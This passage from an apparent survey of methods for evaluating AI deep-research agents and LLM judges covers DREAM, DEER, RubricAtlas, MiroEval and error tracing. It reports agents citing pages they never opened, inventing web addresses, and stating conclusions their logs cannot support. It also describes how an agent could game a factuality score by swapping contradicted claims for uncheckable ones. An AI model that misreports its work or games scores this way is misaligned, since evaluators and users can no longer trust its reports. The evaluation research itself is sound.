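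*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The researchers then showed judges false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical copies from different outlets. Phi4, a small open model, accepted 21% of the claims with one report and 90% with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

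A note saying that the copies came from one source didn't make the models count carefully either. It barely changed Phi4's answers. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim but also stopped accepting true ones, even though it had accepted most claims when given a single report and no note. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) similarly argue in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that the value of telling a model to count each source once depends on how the model behaves without the instruction.

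Removing the copies before the judge saw them worked better. In a test with real articles and inserted claims, Metales and colleagues showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims it accepted fell from at least 57% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. But text-matching software found none of the copies that language models had reworded. A second detector, which checks whether an article adds new names, numbers or quotations, caught 81–91% of these. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add such details.

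Scientific papers raise the same problem, since one trial can lead to several publications. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a medical claim, a paper supporting it, and two further papers, one from the same trial and one from a separate trial. When asked which of the two was independent, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten runs for each of three claims. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it apparently didn't use this knowledge, and counted the second paper from the same trial as independent support in all 15 runs.

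For each of two further claims, GPT-5.5 made this error in four runs in five, but in none when the prompt included the trial numbers and told it to group papers by trial. Two smaller models still made it every time. GPT-5.5 did better on directness and contrary evidence. It set aside results for the wrong patients and registered conflicting results in every run. These results come from only 14 medical cases, which is enough to justify testing a judge but too few to estimate how often judges fail.

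They also suggest having the judge name the study or dataset behind each source, then using a program to count the different names. If the judge can't identify a source's origin, "unknown" is a better answer than "independent".

### A judge that searches

Only a judge that can look beyond the report can discover that a cited study is out of date. Ben Avraham and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, generalize this into a principle called capability parity, under which a judge should have abilities similar to those of the agent it grades, including web search. Otherwise, they argue, smooth writing and citations that match the text create a "Mirage of Synthesis" that hides false facts and poor reasoning.

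Their system, DREAM, works in two phases. First, an agent with web search researches the question and writes criteria for it without seeing the report. DREAM then sends each criterion to the simplest kind of judge that can handle it, which may be a model without tools, a fixed series of steps or a searching agent. It produces six scores:

| Score | How DREAM calculates it |
|---|---|
| Key-information coverage | The share of essential facts in the report, from a list of yes-or-no questions |
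| Reasoning quality | 10 points, minus deductions for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence |
| Factuality | Web searches for evidence for and against the 30 most important claims, cited or not |
| Citation integrity | The harmonic mean of how often claims have citations and how well those citations support them |
| Domain authoritativeness | The average rating of the websites cited |
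| Writing quality | A fixed rubric for ideas, organization and sentences |

The reasoning score comes from probes, each made up of a difficult question about the topic and a plan for checking the answer. For the asthma report, the question might be whether admissions also fell in cities without a charge. The judge would extract the report's reasoning on this point, look up admissions in similar cities, and check the reasoning against them.

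For factuality, DREAM avoids searching for the claim itself. To check "inflation dropped to 2%", it searches for "current inflation rate", which is less likely to return only pages that agree. It then goes through the results twice, once for supporting passages and once for opposing ones, and labels the claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is

$$F = \frac{N_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partial}}}{N_{\text{supported}} + N_{\text{partial}} + N_{\text{contradicted}}}$$

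The score excludes unverifiable claims, so an agent can raise it by replacing a contradicted claim with one that nobody can check. Suppose DREAM finds six of the asthma report's ten claims supported, one partially supported, one contradicted and two unverifiable. The score is 6.5/8, or 0.81. If the agent replaced the contradicted claim with an unverifiable one, the score would rise to 6.5/7, or 0.93. This is another reason to publish how many claims received each verdict.

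People rated the criteria for qualities such as relevance, clarity and how easy they were to verify, to test whether searching improves them. The yes-or-no questions averaged 0.92 out of 1 when the agent could search and 0.79 when a model wrote them in one step from memory. The reasoning questions averaged 0.93 with search and 0.70 without.

### Tests with outdated, false and illogical content

For 20 questions about fast-changing subjects, Ben Avraham and colleagues had an agent write one report with information up to December 2025 and two more that could use nothing published after an earlier date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was DREAM's judge. These are the average scores:

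| Information up to | DREAM: key-information coverage | DeepResearch Bench: comprehensiveness | DeepResearch Bench: insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 79.4 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| January 2025 | 44.8 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| January 2024 | 22.3 | 44.8 | 41.7 |

DeepResearch Bench scored three reports on a question about the current pope. It gave the highest comprehensiveness score to the report with the oldest information, although a new pope took office in May 2025. DREAM gave both outdated reports a score of zero.

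The test favours DREAM to some extent, because a checklist built from recent news will penalize a report that can't include that news. Still, a reader would want that penalty when the question is about current events. DREAM also wrongly scored the January 2025 report above the current one on two of the 20 questions. And key-information coverage checks only whether the report mentions a fact, so it doesn't measure the quality of the evidence for that fact.

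In the test with 15 pairs of claims, DREAM's factuality score fell almost proportionally as the share of false claims rose. This is strong evidence that checking truth and checking citations are different tasks, but weaker evidence that searching helps. Many of the false claims are famous myths, such as a flat Earth or a staged Moon landing, which a capable judge could reject from memory. A fairer test would use obscure or very recent facts and include the same judge without search.

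Ben Avraham and colleagues also put faults such as circular arguments and cherry-picked evidence into ten well-written reports. DREAM's reasoning score fell by about 40% on average, compared with 9% for DeepResearch Bench, which sometimes gave the faulty version a higher score.

### DEER's expert guidance

DREAM has an agent work out what a good report should contain, while *DEER* relies on experts. *DEER*, developed mainly at LG AI Research, derives seven dimensions with 25 subdimensions from about 80 standards for reports in 20 fields. A judge model uses a fixed list of 101 items to score five of the dimensions: fulfilling the request, sound analysis, coherent structure, format and style, and ethics. The other two, information integrity and information sufficiency, concern evidence, and a program calculates them from verdicts on individual claims.

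Scoring information integrity separately from format and style makes weak evidence visible. GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no web search scored 8.06 out of 10 for format and style and 2.11 for information integrity. With web search, it scored 8.15 and 5.63.

For each of the 50 tasks, an expert also wrote guidance for the judge, and a second expert reviewed it. The guidance is a list of statements the judge can check about what the report must contain. For a task about the value iteration algorithm, one of the 12 statements requires an example in which the algorithm fails to converge at the expected rate. For the asthma question, an expert might name the two largest studies and require the report to explain why they disagree. The judge is not allowed to give a high score to a report that doesn't meet the guidance.

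To test this, two experts rated each of 45 reports, taking an average of an hour and a half per report. Five judge models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, graded the same reports with more and more help. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among raters and corrects for chance.

| What the judge received | Agreement with experts on pairs of reports | Agreement among judges (alpha) |
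|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 66% | 0.46 |
| The five dimensions | 80% | 0.32 |
| The 101 detailed items | 78% | 0.33 |
| The items and expert guidance | 84% | 0.55 |

Adding the experts' knowledge improved agreement with experts, but adding the detailed items didn't. The experts rated each report's overall quality, so the 84% doesn't show that DEER's evidence scores are right.

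### Claims without a citation

The asthma report's two uncited claims lower its citation recall, but that score doesn't measure whether the claims are true or whether a source elsewhere in the report supports them.

*DEER* looks for such a source. Its judge, GPT-5-mini, sorts every claim into one of six types:

- A: the claim has its own citation.
- B: the supporting citation is elsewhere in the same section.
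- C: the supporting citation is in an earlier section.
- D: the claim only summarizes the report or describes its structure.
- E: the claim needs no citation, for example because it is common knowledge.
- F: the claim needs a source, but the report has none.

For types B and C, the judge finds the sentence the claim depends on and checks the claim against that sentence's source. For example, if the asthma report says "The fall was steepest in the first year" without a citation, the judge can check the claim against the page that the previous sentence cites for the fall itself.

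In a test on 131 such claims, this method found about 74% of the correct citations, and about 71% of the citations it found were correct. Collecting every citation within a window of 15 sentences found 93% of the correct ones, but only 56% of the citations it collected were correct. The sorting is less reliable, with an F1 of 0.68 at the settings *DEER* recommends.

DEER doesn't search the web for type F claims, so it can't distinguish true ones from invented ones. DREAM does search, as does ReportBench, a benchmark that *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes. *DeepResearchEval* uses a search agent to label each statement right, wrong or unknown, and *DeepFact* (2026) uses a verifier that reads the whole report for context before it searches.

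An uncited claim that a search confirms still deserves no credit for evidence, because the reader has no source to check.

### Turning evidence quality into numbers

*DEER* calculates information integrity from measures such as the share of checkable claims that their sources support, the share of sources that are reliable and support a claim, and how evenly the report uses its sources. It calls the first of these "claim factuality", but a false claim passes if the cited page contains it. The evenness score, out of 10, is

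$$D = 10\left(1 - \frac{H - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}\right), \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2$$

where $N$ is the number of sources and $s_i$ is source $i$'s share of the citations. In the asthma report, three of the eight citations go to the press release. If the other five go to five different pages, then $N = 6$ and

$$H = \left(\tfrac{3}{8}\right)^2 + 5\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^2 = 0.219$$

This gives a score of 9.4. If the agent replaced the three citations of the press release with one citation each of three news sites that reprinted it, the score would rise to a perfect 10, although the evidence would be no more independent. Measuring how evenly an agent cites its sources is therefore a poor substitute for finding out where they come from.

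Information sufficiency combines the share of claims that have a traceable source with the numbers of supported claims, citations and sources. A report needs 37 supporting sources for full marks on the source count, so the asthma report, which has four, gets 1 out of 10. This target makes sense for a broad survey, but it would reward padding in a report on a narrow question with only five good studies.

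All these numbers depend on the verifier. Two people checked 87 claims and labelled 82 as supported, so a verifier that approved every claim would have been right 94% of the time. GPT-5-mini, with the cheap settings that *DEER* recommends, was right 77% of the time. On a more balanced set that included deliberately altered claims, it was right 88% of the time. DEER's evidence scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for measuring how much of a particular report is well supported.

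### Live search or a fixed set of documents

Searching makes a judge slower and more expensive. DREAM checks 30 claims per report with at least two searches each, so it runs at least 60 searches, plus any for its reasoning probes. DEER, which opens only the pages that the report cites, costs about $0.50 to $1.00 per report.

Results also change as the web changes. For a question about TikTok's legal status, DREAM's checklist from late December 2025 required the report to say that about 31 days remained before a deadline. A correct report written a week later would have failed that item. Evaluators should therefore save the checklist and the pages found. They should also limit the judge's search to what was available when the agent ran, because otherwise a report written in March could lose points for missing a study published in June.

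A judge's search can also fail. It may miss a study behind a paywall or return a page about a different city. The possible verdicts should therefore include "unknown", and the judge should record its searches so that a person can tell whether a claim is false or the search failed.

The most serious problem is that the judge and the agent may rely on the same bad page. A judge that searches for asthma admissions after the charge could easily use a news story based on the press release to "confirm" the agent's claim. The two models may also share a misconception. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more readily when they already find the wrong answer plausible. A different judge model may help with shared misconceptions, but not if both models read the same page. One precaution is to let the judge mark a claim as confirmed only if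 it finds at least one supporting source with a different origin from those the agent cited.

A fixed set of documents stays the same when the web changes, and experts can check the sources in advance. It is better for comparing two versions of an agent, because a change in score can't come from a change in search results. It also suits questions about private files or a closed period, and checks of faithfulness, which need only saved copies of the cited pages. For the asthma question, experts could collect the relevant studies up to a certain date and record which ones share patient data, so the judge wouldn't have to work out which studies are independent.

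However, a report scored against a fixed set could lose points for citing a good study that the experts overlooked, and the set becomes outdated as new studies appear. Live search is worth the extra work when the answer may have changed recently or when nobody knows beforehand which sources matter. An evaluator can also combine the two by scoring against the fixed set and using live search to find sources that experts should consider adding.

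## Judging analytical depth

A verifier can check "admissions fell by 12%" against the page cited for it. A judge deciding whether the asthma report makes sense of its conflicting findings has no such page and must assess the report's own reasoning, which people also find hard. Two annotators for *AnalysisBank* (2026), a library of analysis patterns for writing financial reports, ranked three reports by insight in each of 30 sets. They chose the same best report in 67% of sets, twice the rate expected by chance, but agreed on the second-best in only 37%, which is close to chance.

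Judges can mistake length, jargon and wide coverage for depth. *ReportLogic* tested six general-purpose judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on reports with surface changes that left their logic intact. Of these changes, added length most consistently led judges to prefer the altered version.

A vague scale makes such mistakes more likely. *DR³-Eval* (2026) has the judge rate depth from 1 to 10 and tells it to "BE HARSH". A 7 means "adequate analysis with some depth" and an 8 means "good depth with multiple factors explored", which leaves the judge to decide what separates them. *CogGen* (2026) warns its judge that a long report can be shallow and tells it to look for mechanisms and causal reasoning. But its depth score also includes how completely a report covers the topic, so a report can still gain points by adding subjects.

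### Six signs of depth

Some definitions are more specific. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) defines depth as causal reasoning, explicit assumptions, quantified forecasts, counterpoints and implications for a decision. ReportLogic borrows from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into a claim, the evidence for it, and a "warrant", the reason the evidence supports the claim. His model also allows for qualifiers and rebuttals.

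An evaluator can turn definitions like these into acts that are visible in the text:

| Act | What the asthma report could do |
|---|---|
| Explain a mechanism | Trace how fewer cars could lead to cleaner air and then to fewer asthma attacks |
| Compare alternatives | Consider whether a mild winter could also account for the fall |
| Reconcile conflicting findings | Show why some studies found less asthma and others found no change |
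| State assumptions | Admit that it assumes few families moved in or out of the zone |
| Test a conclusion | Check whether admissions also fell in cities without a charge, as one of DREAM's reasoning probes might |
| Limit a conclusion | Apply the result only to the age groups that the studies covered |

Criteria like these help people agree. When three annotators compared pairs of reports for *ReportLogic* without a rubric, their agreement on which was better was only 0.37 (multi-rater kappa). It rose to 0.67 with general definitions of eight logical qualities and to 0.71 with criteria written for each pair. With the pair-specific criteria, they agreed well on warrants and causal reasoning (0.73) and on qualifiers and counterpoints (0.74), but least on internal consistency (0.42), perhaps because contradictory statements can be many pages apart.

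Judges can also credit a report with reasoning that it doesn't contain. When the researchers damaged the links between evidence and conclusions, OpenAI's o3 preferred the damaged report unusually often. They suspect that models trained to reason fill in the missing steps. If the asthma report lists each study's length in a table but never mentions it again, such a judge might work out for itself that the short studies were the ones that found no change, and credit the report with that explanation. The prompt should require the judge to quote the sentence where the report makes the connection.

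### Scoring against a reference report

Du and colleagues grade depth by comparison with another report on the same question. Their method for DeepResearch Bench has four steps:

1. The judge reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 among comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and a program averages the results.
2. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria that suit the task and gives them weights.
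3. The judge scores the report and a reference report on every criterion.
4. A program combines each report's scores into a weighted average and compares the two.

In a sample task about investing in suburban charging stations for electric cars, insight gets a weight of 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30, instruction-following 0.20 and readability 0.15. The final score is

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

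where a score of 0.5 means that the report is as good as the reference.

Suppose the asthma report gets 8 out of 10 for comprehensiveness, 4 for insight, 8 for instruction-following and 9 for readability. Its average with the sample weights is 6.75. If the reference report averages 8, the final score is 6.75/(6.75 + 8), or 0.46. Doubling the insight score to 8 would raise the final score only to 0.50, so anyone who cares about depth should read the insight score separately.

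The reference report helps the judge. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports with this method, 66.6% without the reference and 58.9% with a simple prompt. Experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. When Du and colleagues removed all the weights, agreement fell only to 71.1%. These figures are for overall quality, so they don't show how well the method measures depth.

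This method's main weakness is its dependence on the reference reports. Du and colleagues took theirs from Google's Gemini Deep Research in April 2025, then used a Gemini model to judge that same product against other agents. Gemini Deep Research came first on depth with 48.5 out of 100, compared with 45.3 for OpenAI's agent. Some of that lead could come from a shared style. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (September 2026) still used this method with the same reference reports, but with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

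A reference report that leaves the asthma conflict unexplained gives the judge no example of the missing explanation. The method also barely reacted to the faulty arguments in Ben Avraham and colleagues' test.

### Questions that experts ask

Even an expert's report is an incomplete standard. *RubricAtlas*, published in October 2026, sorted 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions into 99 types. A typical report covered only about 54% of the analytical questions that recurred in its type, while ten reports together covered 96%. Scoring agents only on the questions from a single expert report raised average scores by 10.5 points and changed the ranking of agents considerably (Kendall's correlation with the full ranking was 0.60).

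RubricAtlas combines questions from many reports. A language model extracts the questions that each report answers and merges those that recur. It then removes company names and dates, and splits each question into required results and yes-or-no checkpoints. This produced 921 questions and 8,160 checkpoints.

One question about oil and gas producers is which capabilities give a firm an advantage over its competitors and whether that advantage can last. The report has to identify the capabilities and give figures for them, compare the firm with named competitors, and examine what could preserve or erode the advantage. A report that compares the firm with an industry average instead of named competitors gets zero for the comparison.

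The score for each question is the average of its required results, and the report's completeness score is

$$C = 100 \times \frac{\sum_q w_q T_q}{\sum_q w_q}$$

where $T_q$ is the score for question $q$, from 0 to 1. The weight $w_q$ is 10 if most expert reports of that type address the question and 20 if fewer do. A report that identifies the capabilities (1), uses an industry average (0) and passes half of the checkpoints on whether the advantage can last (0.5) gets 0.5 for the question.

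Completeness measures only whether the analysis is present, so a report can pass the comparison even if the competitors it names are nothing like the firm. RubricAtlas therefore assesses validity separately, using ten general rules about flaws such as missing steps and overstated causal claims.

Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, agreed well on the checkpoints (a kappa of 0.71) but poorly on the rules (a median kappa of 0.16). On the rule about conflicting evidence and uncertainty, which the asthma report breaks, DeepSeek flagged 706 answers and GPT flagged 193. Both flagged only 41 of the same answers, for a kappa of 0.06. One likely reason for the difference is that each checkpoint specifies what to look for, while the rules leave words such as "overstated" undefined. The researchers keep the validity results out of the completeness score because neither judge's verdicts are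 reliable enough.

The completeness scores do respond to content. When the researchers deleted the passages that answered a question, DeepSeek's average score for it fell from 0.64 to 0.21. Adding 40% irrelevant text had no detectable effect, but with 30 reports the test could rule out only gains larger than about three points. They didn't test padding that stays on topic, which is more likely to fool a judge.

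There is also little independent evidence that the verdicts are right. The only person who graded the checkpoints was the paper's first author, a finance student, who agreed with each judge on 72–74% of a sample that overrepresented difficult cases. The method also needs expert reports, and a question that recurs in them isn't necessarily important.

### Following chains of facts

DRBench Pro measures how much structured knowledge a report covers. Huang and colleagues build a tree of related subjects by following links from a Wikipedia article for up to three steps. Each task uses ten main branches of a tree, and each link in them becomes one criterion. For a question about the origins of roguelike video games, one chain leads from the genre to the 1980 game *Rogue*, then to Ken Arnold, who contributed to it, and then to the software library he wrote for drawing with text characters.

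A flat checklist counts how many of these facts a report includes. Huang and colleagues also consider where the facts are in the tree. Let $x$ be 1 if the report covers a fact and 0 if it doesn't. The breadth and depth scores at that point in the tree are

$$B = 0.6x + 0.4\bar{b} \qquad D = 0.25x + 0.75d\,(0.75 + 0.25x)$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average breadth score of the facts one step further along, and $d$ is a weighted average of their depth scores. The best one has the most weight in $d$, and each one after it has half the weight of the one before. At the end of a chain, both scores equal $x$. If the report skips a fact in the middle of a chain, the formula for depth reduces the credit for everything beyond it.

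For the whole report, breadth $B$ is the unweighted average over the main branches, while depth $D$ again gives the most weight to the best branches. Overall coverage is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{BD}$.

Suppose a tree has two branches, each a chain of three facts. Report X covers all of one chain and none of the other. Report Y covers the first two facts of one chain and the first of the other.

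| | Report X | Report Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flat checklist | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Breadth | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Depth | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Overall coverage | 0.58 | 0.52 |

To test the scores, Huang and colleagues had three experts rate the breadth, depth and overall quality of each of 72 reports, written by six agents on 12 questions. Overall coverage had a Kendall correlation of 0.751 with the experts' ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.508 for a flat checklist using the same verdicts. The correlation for depth was 0.727, and it fell to 0.668 without the reduction for skipped facts. Each correlation is an average over 12 questions with only six reports each, so small differences may be due to chance.

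They also compared three judges with human labels on individual criteria. The scores are macro-F1:

| Judge | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

Agreement is still higher with two verdicts than with three after correcting for guessing, but only slightly for Gemini, which gets 79% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement with two verdicts and 71% with three.

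The method's weakness is that a report can recite these facts without explaining anything. The roguelike task is to explain why the genre's defining features lasted so long, but a report can meet the criteria just by stating facts such as who wrote the software library. The experts' depth ratings may still match the scores because agents that research a subject further also tend to explain it better.

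Report length also has some effect on coverage. When Huang and colleagues set a target of 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by almost half and its coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Gemma 4 31B's reports grew from 643 to 1,035 words, and its coverage rose from 32.1% to 34.0%. The same three models still ranked highest, so length explains only part of the differences between models.

### More findings or an explanation?

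One revision of the asthma report adds four studies, two that found less asthma after the charge and two that found no change. Another adds no studies but points out that the studies that found no change followed children for one year, while the others followed them for at least three. It argues that asthma takes time to respond to cleaner air and concludes that the charge may reduce asthma after several years.

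A suitable depth criterion is: "The report identifies a difference in study design that could explain why some studies found less asthma and others found no change, and explains how it could do so." This contains two requirements, so the table splits it and adds criteria for coverage, testing and limits:

| Criterion | Original | More findings | Conflict explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The report gives findings on both sides. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
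| 2. The report cites at least six studies of asthma. | No | Yes | No |
| 3. It identifies a difference in design between the studies that found less asthma and those that found no change. | No | No | Yes |
| 4. It explains how that difference could have produced the conflicting results. | No | No | Yes |
| 5. It considers another possible reason for the conflict, such as the children's ages. | No | No | No |
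| 6. It limits its conclusion to the periods for which the studies found an effect. | No | No | Yes |

On coverage (criteria 1 and 2), the revision with more findings scores 100% and the one with the explanation scores 50%. On depth (criteria 3 to 6), they score 0% and 75%. Both revisions meet criterion 1, but only the one with more findings meets criterion 2, and only the one with the explanation meets criteria 3, 4 and 6. A single score for all six criteria would still put the revision with the explanation ahead, by four to two, but five more criteria like the second would reverse the order. Coverage and depth should therefore have separate scores.

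Agents often failed synthesis criteria in Sharma and colleagues' tests, so it is useful to keep criteria 3 and 4 separate to show where a report's synthesis stops.

A rubric could instead deduct points for the missing explanation. A sample rubric in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* does this with a criterion called "Listing Without Analysis".

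An invented explanation could still pass, so a verifier should check the follow-up periods against the cited studies. If one study followed children for five years and found no change, follow-up time can't be the whole explanation.

### Can a checklist recognize an original insight?

People write criteria for the content they expect, so a checklist may reward predictable analysis and miss the best idea in a report. Suppose an agent discovers that the city's hospitals changed how they record asthma in the same year that the charge began. Some of the fall in admissions might then be due to the recording change. A rubric that requires a discussion of follow-up periods would give the report no credit for this discovery.

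Criteria can leave room for unanticipated insights by describing what a report should do without specifying what it should say. A report could meet the criterion "The report gives a reason why the studies disagree" by pointing out that only some of them used hospital records, even if nobody had thought of that reason before. But such criteria can become too vague. In the general rubric of *Dr. Bench*, one criterion is whether a report proposes "innovative ideas or future research directions", which a routine closing call for more research would satisfy.

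RubricAtlas doubles the weight of questions that only a minority of expert reports address. These questions separated agents more clearly than the common ones did. However, each of them typically appears in eight expert reports, and the method usually drops a question that appears in fewer than three, so an idea that is new to the field would probably get no credit.

Another solution is to write the criteria after reading the reports. *ReportLogic* has Claude 4.5 Sonnet read both reports in a pair before writing the criteria for comparing them, so the criteria can cover an argument that only one report makes. The judges that *ReportLogic* tested agreed with people more often when using these criteria than when using general ones. However, each pair has its own standard, so scores are hard to compare across pairs.

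Pairwise judging can also help because the judge can consider any difference between two reports. Wu and colleagues tested their comparison method on 119 revised reports for which people had confirmed the change in quality. It reached a macro-F1 of 64.2%, compared with 37.8% for a pointwise method with the same coverage. Comparison helped the judge notice changes in quality, but the judge still made many mistakes, and the test wasn't specifically about original ideas.

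These replies only partly answer the objection. A checklist is good at detecting missing steps, such as the asthma report's failure to explain its conflicting findings, and a predictable step can still be essential. The evaluator can also have the judge quote the most important argument that no criterion covers, and an expert can then decide whether it is new and correct.

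## Grading the agent's reasoning and tool use

A judge that has the trajectory, the log of the agent's steps, can check whether the agent read the pages it cites, left out something important, reported findings it never made, and reached a sound conclusion by a sound method. An agent that reads one press release and concludes that the congestion charge may reduce asthma could be right by luck, and the same method could give a wrong answer to the next question.

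### Pages the agent never opened

GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 5's logs that it had opened only 2% of its cited pages (34 of 1,458). Each agent wrote more than 40 of its 65 reports without opening any of the pages it cited.

Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet may contain the right percentage, but the conditions attached to a finding are often further down the page. When the researchers gave the agents the full text of the cited documents, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Claude. When they also told the agents to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the shares fell to 12% and 25%. Citing a page without opening it is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the agent made an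 error.

Invented web addresses are more common in deep research than in ordinary search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports rates of 10.7% for two deep research agents and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. A program can flag suspicious addresses by comparing the links in the report with those in the agent's log.

The log also contains the agent's search queries. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) warns that accurate citations can come from an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. If the agent searched only for "congestion charge reduces asthma", every citation might be correct even though the studies that found no change never came up.

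*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that lists of an agent's actions often leave out which source supports which claim, and that agents should link each key claim to its evidence. If an agent doesn't, the evaluator has to reconstruct the links.

### Tracing in both directions

The evaluator can do this in four steps:

1. **List the tool results.** A program numbers every result and stores the query or address with the full text that came back. It also records whether the agent opened the page or received only a snippet.
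2. **Trace each key claim to a result.** For every main conclusion and the figures behind it, the judge quotes the result that supports it. If there is none, the claim is untraced.
3. **Trace each important result to the report.** The judge lists the results that bear on the main question, preferably before it reads the report, and then checks whether the report includes them.
4. **Mark contradictions.** The judge notes where two results conflict, or where the report conflicts with a result, and whether the report resolves the conflict.

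Here is how part of the record might look for the asthma report:

| Item | What the judge finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The report states that admissions fell by 12%. | The agent opened a press release with this figure. | Traced |
| The report states that the agent compared admissions before and after the charge. | The log contains no admissions data and no calculation. | Untraced |
| The report cites a large study that found less asthma. | The agent saw only a search snippet. | Traced to a snippet |
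| One study warns that many families left the zone. | The report doesn't mention the warning. | Dropped |
| Two studies disagree about whether asthma fell. | The report lists both without an explanation. | Unresolved contradiction |

An untraced claim can still be true, because the model may have learned the fact in training or the log may be incomplete. But if the log is complete, an untraced statement about the agent's own work, such as the comparison of admissions, is more serious. A report has to leave out most of what the agent read, so the judge should count an omission as a fault only if the missing result would change a conclusion or how strongly the report should state it.

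### MiroEval's process scores

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MiroEval*, graded the process as well as the report for 13 research agents in March 2026. Their process judge, GPT-5.2, works from a version of the log divided into steps such as searching, reading and revising, with the key findings listed. It scores the process on five measures:

- Search breadth is the range of sources and perspectives the agent explores.
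- Analytical depth is how far it follows up on its first results.
- Progressive refinement is how well it improves early conclusions as evidence comes in.
- Critical thinking is how it handles weak or conflicting sources.
- Efficiency is how well it avoids repeated searches and material it never uses.

Three alignment scores relate the process to the report. Process-to-report measures how well the report covers the main findings in the log. Report-to-process measures how well the log supports the report's main conclusions. The contradiction score measures whether the agent notices and resolves conflicts between sources. The overall process score gives equal weight to the average of the five process measures and the average of the three alignment scores.

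These are the results for five of the agents on the 70 text-only tasks:

| Agent | Average of the five process measures | Process-to-report | Report-to-process | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 70.4 | 87.0 | 63.3 | 86.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 72.0 | 83.6 | 59.0 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 68.2 | 72.9 | 50.6 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Research | 64.8 | 81.0 | 47.1 | 73.5 |
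| Doubao Deep Research | 53.9 | 65.7 | 36.8 | 54.2 |

All 13 agents scored 20 to 34 points lower on report-to-process than on process-to-report. They used most of what they found but also added a lot that the judge couldn't trace to the log. Ye and colleagues suggest that the agents may have invented this material, reasoned without writing it down, or taken steps that the log left out. The scores don't show which explanation is right. Logs from commercial agents could well be missing steps, because an evaluator can grade only the steps that the company makes available.

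One task was to find which companies hired the most graduates of China's leading universities. MiroThinker-H1 decided early to count only jobs at companies, found the public records too incomplete for a ranking, and gave a list of likely major employers instead of a top ten. Two related agents relied more on searching but drew more conclusions that their logs didn't support.

Specificity was the lowest of the five report-quality scores for every agent on the text-only tasks, 9 to 16 points below coverage. Ye and colleagues conclude that agents find the right topics but give too little detailed evidence. However, they label this score "Query Specification" in their table, so it is unclear how much it measures detail and how much it measures fit to the task.

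Process scores correlated strongly (0.88) with the combined score for report quality and factual accuracy, but the two scores overlap because the process score includes alignment scores that depend partly on the report. In the published averages for text-only tasks, the correlation is about 0.86 for the full process score and 0.78 for the five process measures alone. These correlations are also between agents' averages, so they don't show that a good process score predicts a good individual report.

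The scores also depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave six agents process scores 17 to 21 points higher than GPT-5.2 did, although the agents' overall order stayed the same. Five volunteers ranked ten agents in nearly the same order as MiroEval, but they ranked overall quality on only five tasks, so their rankings don't test the individual process measures. The company MiroMind built both MiroEval and MiroThinker-H1, which ranked first.

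### Finding the agent that introduced an error

Many research systems consist of several agents. A searcher collects and summarizes pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A mistake by any of them can reach the reader.

The method that Hirsch and colleagues published in August 2026 starts with a sentence in the report that its citations don't support, and works backwards. It compares the sentence with the material that its author, usually the orchestrator, had received:

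1. If none of that material supports the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
2. If only uncited material supports it, the error is reliance on uncited input.
3. If cited material supports it but the sentence has no citation, the error is uncited output.
4. If the sentence has citations but lacks some that it needs, the error is insufficient citations.

If the sentence passes all four tests, the algorithm moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the tests. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original page. In one case, a researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator repeated the point without the citation, so the error was uncited output.

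When Hirsch and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's labels with people's, they also found that the model chose the same supporting passages as people did for 75% of the relevant sentences. The choice of passage determines which agent the algorithm examines next.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 questions:

| System | Report errors traced to the orchestrator | Hallucinations as a share of report errors |
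|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% | 95% |

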